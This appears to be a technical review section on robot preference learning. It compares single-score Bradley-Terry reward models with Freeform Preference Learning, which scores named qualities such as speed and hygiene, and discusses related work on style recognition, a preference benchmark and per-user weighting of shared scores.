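Even a reward model that recognised a gentle placement would have to weigh gentleness against the other qualities people care about. Torne and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked people to compare a robot arm's attempts to put toast on a plate. In one attempt, the arm might pick up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another, it might use a spatula but drop the toast. Which attempt is better overall depends on which quality the viewer has in mind.

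Their method, Freeform Preference Learning or FPL (June 2026), asks about each quality separately.

### What a single score loses

Suppose a robot lays a plate on a table twice. In attempt A it is fast but the plate lands hard, and in attempt B it is slow and gentle. Two people with different priorities answer three questions:

| Question | Person who values speed | Person who values care |
|---|---|---|
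| Which is better? | A | B |
| Which is faster? | A | A |
| Which is more careful? | B | B |

The answers to the first question contradict each other. A reward model with one score can do no better than score A and B equally, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each answer. It would learn the same thing from random answers, and more answers from the same two people wouldn't help.

The answers to the other two questions agree. If the speed score puts A ahead by 3 points and the care score puts B ahead by 3, the model gives every answer a probability of 0.95, and each loss is only 0.05.

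With more than two attempts, using a single score can also resolve the disagreement by a rule nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that when labels depend on information the model isn't given, such as who gave them, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule based on how often each option beats a randomly chosen alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof. At the lowest loss, each option's average predicted chance of winning must equal its actual average win rate, so an option with a higher average gets a higher score. The paper is about language models, but the proof applies to any options that people compare in pairs. It assumes unlimited data and a network that can give each option any score.

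Take three attempts: F is fast and rough, M is fairly fast and careful, and S is slow and careful. Suppose 60% of people care most about speed and rank them F, M, S. The other 40% care most about care and rank them M, S, F. The percentages show how often each attempt wins:

| Attempt | Against F | Against M | Against S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| M | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
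| S | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for F, 1.55 for M and 0 for S. The model therefore predicts that M beats F 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer F. Without S, a slow video that nobody ranks first, F would have scored highest and the robot would have learned to imitate F instead of M.

One might instead learn a separate reward for each group of people. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) tried this with a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf was full, so adding the banana might make other fruit fall. The other shelves were for cooked meals and for toys. In simulations with pairs of users who had different preferences, a single reward did not get more accurate with more answers, but a model with two rewards did.

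Comparisons of two attempts may not contain enough information to separate the groups, so Myers and colleagues asked for rankings instead. Their theory guarantees that rankings of at least six attempts each can distinguish two rewards. The method requires the number of groups in advance. One person may also belong to different groups at different times, such as when a usually timid driver is in a hurry.

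### Scoring each quality by name

In FPL, an annotator watches two videos side by side and picks the better one for each quality, or calls them equal. For the toast task, people first wrote their own list of qualities. They used 41 different labels, which fall into six broad topics, including speed, hygiene and plating quality.

One reward model scores all the qualities for a task. It is built on Qwen 3.5 VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion weights, and its input is a question such as "What is the score for speed?" followed by images from two cameras. It gives a score at each time step, and the sum is the attempt's score $r_\phi(\tau, l_k)$ for the quality named $l_k$. The loss for one pair of videos is the Bradley-Terry loss, added up over the qualities:

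$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau_k^+, l_k) - r_\phi(\tau_k^-, l_k)\big)$$

Here $\tau_k^+$ is the attempt the annotator preferred on quality $k$ and $\tau_k^-$ is the other one. The preferred attempt can differ from one quality to the next. Torne and colleagues drop the answers in which the annotator judged the videos equal.

The model then scores every attempt in the dataset, and a second step standardises the scores:

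$$\tilde r_k = \frac{r_\phi(\tau, l_k) - \mu_k}{d_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average score for that quality and $d_k$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the raw scores for speed average 105 with a standard deviation of 2, and those for hygiene average −3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A speed score of 109 and a hygiene score of −2 both become 2.0. A user can then ask for 2.0 on either quality without knowing its raw scale, which comparisons leave partly arbitrary. Adding a constant to every attempt's score has no effect on the standardised values.

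The policy is π0.5, fine-tuned to imitate all the attempts, including the bad ones, with their standardised scores written into the instruction. Its loss is the flow-matching error with the scores as extra inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(a_t, t \mid s, \tilde r_1, \dots, \tilde r_K) - (a - \epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

This resembles the positive and negative labels of $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$, but it uses a number for each quality instead of a single label. When the robot runs, the user enters the scores they want.

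### Four real tasks and two simulated ones

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a real Franka arm. For the table task, people judged how well the arm placed each item and how formal the layout was. For the shorts task, they judged ten qualities, including the wrinkles in each fold.

The main comparison was with a policy trained the same way on a single overall preference. One version used the same number of video pairs as FPL. The other used roughly as many labels, which meant showing people far more pairs (1,492 for the toast, compared with 295). For the shorts this would have cost too much, so that version had 1,336 labels where ten for each of the 239 pairs would have made 2,390. A third policy had no preferences and imitated the demonstrations plus the robot's successful attempts. The table gives success rates from about 20 attempts each:

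| Task | Video pairs for FPL | Imitating successes | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 325 | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate the toast | 295 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

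The reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 75% and 37%, so it comes from the four real tasks. The bowl task inflates it a little. There were three bowls, and the policies without separate scores apparently had no way to know which one the user wanted, so they did about as well as guessing. Without that task, FPL averages 73% and the next-best method 40%, a gain of 33 points.

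Overall preferences did little better with several times as many videos, so the extra labels don't explain the result. Each FPL label was also about 1.85 times as fast to collect, because an annotator who has watched two videos can answer several questions about them. At that rate, judging five qualities takes about 2.7 times as long as making one overall choice.

The separate scores also gave the robot more useful feedback during a long task. In a table-setting example, they changed as the arm placed each item, while the overall score jumped near the end, when the arm had not finished any particular step.

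The results were closer in simulation. In one task, an arm had to put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping them. FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts and the policy with more overall labels in 79%, which is well within the margin of error. When Torne and colleagues kept FPL's reward model but averaged its scores into a single weight for each attempt, success fell to 18%. On this task, giving the policy a score as an input seems to have mattered more than having several scores.

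### Asking for combinations the robot has not seen

The other simulated task tested whether the policy could combine qualities. An arm had to put a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. When asked to use the right peg and move fast, FPL succeeded every time and took 253 steps on average. The policy trained on more overall labels succeeded 95% of the time but took 392 steps. FPL was faster than any demonstration on the right peg, so it had applied what it learned about speed on the left peg.

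Users can also change the scores they ask for without retraining the policy. When the researchers asked the same FPL policy for the left peg, it again succeeded every time. But the policies with one overall score also succeeded at least 96% of the time, perhaps because, with only two pegs, asking for a low overall score amounts to asking for the other peg. The real bowl task is a better test because it had three choices. FPL put the cube in the requested bowl 81% of the time.

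Someone still has to choose sensible target scores, and the policy accepts only the qualities it trained on.

### No test on an unseen task

Torne and colleagues didn't test a reward model on any task missing from its comparison data. Each task had its own preference data, and even the switch between pegs used a quality that people had already labelled. All the tests on real robots used the same kind of arm. FPL is therefore a good way to learn preferences about a known task, but it hasn't been shown to work as a preference prior.

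Its design would make such a test fairly easy. People judged smoothness and speed in several of the tasks, so a reward model could learn "smooth" from the toast, plate and cube tasks, then score how smoothly a robot folds shorts. The standardised scores would need careful interpretation because they are relative to each task's data. If every attempt at folding was slow, an attempt with a speed score of 2.0 would still be slow.

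The closest evidence comes from Hwang and colleagues, whose reward model reached 66% accuracy on an unseen simulated task after learning from choices with reasons. The same reason, such as keeping a firm grasp, could apply to more than one task. A named quality helps across tasks only if the model treats its synonyms alike, since one annotator may write "fast" and another "speed". Encouragingly, when they replaced the reason "the cube is larger" with 16 different wordings, accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task rose from 82% to 87%.

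### Recognising named styles on new tasks

Hong and colleagues did test named qualities on new tasks, using a model that learns to recognise styles such as "grasp low" and then labels the new demonstrations itself. It trains on two losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recognition}}$$

The first is the error in predicting the robot's actions. The second is the error in answering a question about the style, given three camera frames and the arm's position in each.

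The recogniser averaged 96.4% accuracy on new tasks. It made no mistakes about the height of the grasp, the height of the release or the angle of the gripper, but it was right 92% of the time about whether the arm kept clear of an obstacle and 90% of the time about where the arm placed the object. A general vision-language model of the same size averaged 52%, about as good as guessing, though it received only the images.

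The resulting gain in following requests was 24.4 percentage points overall, ranging from 16 points for placement to 31 for grasp height. In two tests, labelling ten demonstrations by hand and discarding the other 90 worked nearly as well. With the hand labels, the robot followed 75% of placement requests and 86% of grasp requests, compared with 83% and 90% with the automatic labels. The recogniser therefore saves only a few minutes of labelling for a single new task with two styles, though it would save more across many tasks and styles.

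The real arm followed all 20 requests when pushing a bowl and 17 of 20 in billiards.

Hong and colleagues also gave the robot two requests at once, such as releasing the object from a low height and in a corner. It followed both in 94% of attempts, compared with 43% after training on unlabelled demonstrations. Unlike the test with the two pegs, this one used only combinations that had appeared in the demonstrations.

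The fixed vocabulary limits what the method can learn. In the simulated demonstrations, a low grasp was at 20% to 30% of the object's height and a high one at 70% to 80%. The recogniser labels even a grasp at the middle "low" or "high", because it has no label for a grasp that is neither. If nobody has demonstrated a gentle release on any task, labelling more recordings won't produce one.

These styles are also easier to transfer than opinions. A grasp's height can be measured, so people with opposite tastes would agree on whether it is low.

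### A harder benchmark

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 312 simulated tasks to separate completing a task from doing it the way a user wants. It covers 37 preferences, such as avoiding an object, picking up a mug by its handle, or using a coaster because the user likes to protect the table. The robot learns these preferences from demonstrations that a program generated and people reviewed, so the benchmark doesn't test learning from comparisons.

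Without further training, π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with a preference about motion, but its satisfaction score was only 24%. This score measures how well the robot followed the preference, and a failed task scores zero.

Fine-tuning raised average preference satisfaction to 82%. In a new layout, with the same tasks and preferences, satisfaction fell to 28%, mostly because the robot completed only 37% of tasks, down from 85%. If we divide satisfaction by the success rate, the robot scored about 97% on the tasks it completed in familiar layouts and 76% in new ones. Results were also poor when both the layout and the task were new.

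Combining preferences was difficult too. After learning two preferences separately, the robot completed the task and followed both in 25% of attempts. After learning one preference alone and both together, it couldn't follow the other preference alone. FPL may have done better with the pegs because every attempt in its data was scored on both qualities, including attempts that were good on one and bad on the other.

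The comparison with Hong and colleagues is also uneven, because their robot trained on 100 demonstrations of each new task. Named qualities seem to transfer best when the robot gets separate help with the new task.

### Shared qualities and personal weights

These results suggest a different design for a universal prior, though this is an inference and nobody has tested the whole of it. The scores for named qualities might transfer between tasks and people, while each person decides how much each quality counts. For user $u$, the total score of an attempt would be

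$$R_u(\tau) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(\tau)$$

where $r_k$ is the shared score for quality $k$ and $w_{u,k}$ is that user's weight.

Suppose the toast attempt with bare fingers scores −1 for hygiene and 1 for handling, and the attempt with the spatula scores 1 and −1. A user who weights hygiene 3 and handling 1 gives the first attempt −2 and the second 2. A user with the opposite weights gives them 2 and −2. The two users disagree about which attempt is better but can share a reward model. Human-likeness, the single quality in Ding and colleagues' prior, could be one of the scores.

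This is the weighted sum that Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017, with learned scores in place of hand-written features. A new user might therefore need to give only enough comparisons to set a few weights.

People seem to weight qualities such as speed differently. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 people adjusted the reward for a simulated lunar lander, and their weights for speed ranged from −10 to 1. Some of this spread may reflect different guesses about which numbers would produce a good landing, rather than different preferences.

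People can also differ in what they mean by a quality. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) asked people how a robot should behave near a stove. Seven gave the general answer that it should stay further away as the stove gets hotter. One wanted it at least half the countertop's width away whenever the stove was on, and another didn't care where it was beyond a certain distance. They agreed that the robot should keep away from the stove but not on how far, so a shared score for "safe distance" would suit some of them better than others.

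A fixed set of weights may not even describe one person. Suppose a user cares first about keeping a delivery robot off the lawn and only then about saving time. If the robot loses 10 points for each metre of lawn it crosses and 1 point for each second it takes, it won't cross a metre of lawn to save 5 seconds, but it will to save 60. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) handles such cases with a strict order of priorities. On short tasks with a robot arm, a weighted sum could match the strict ordering, but in a controlled test with obstacles it did so only within a narrow range of weights.

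*TacStyle* (2026), which adjusts a robot's style on tasks that depend on touch, learns only one quality at a time. It leaves combined requests, such as wiping firmly but slowly, to future work.
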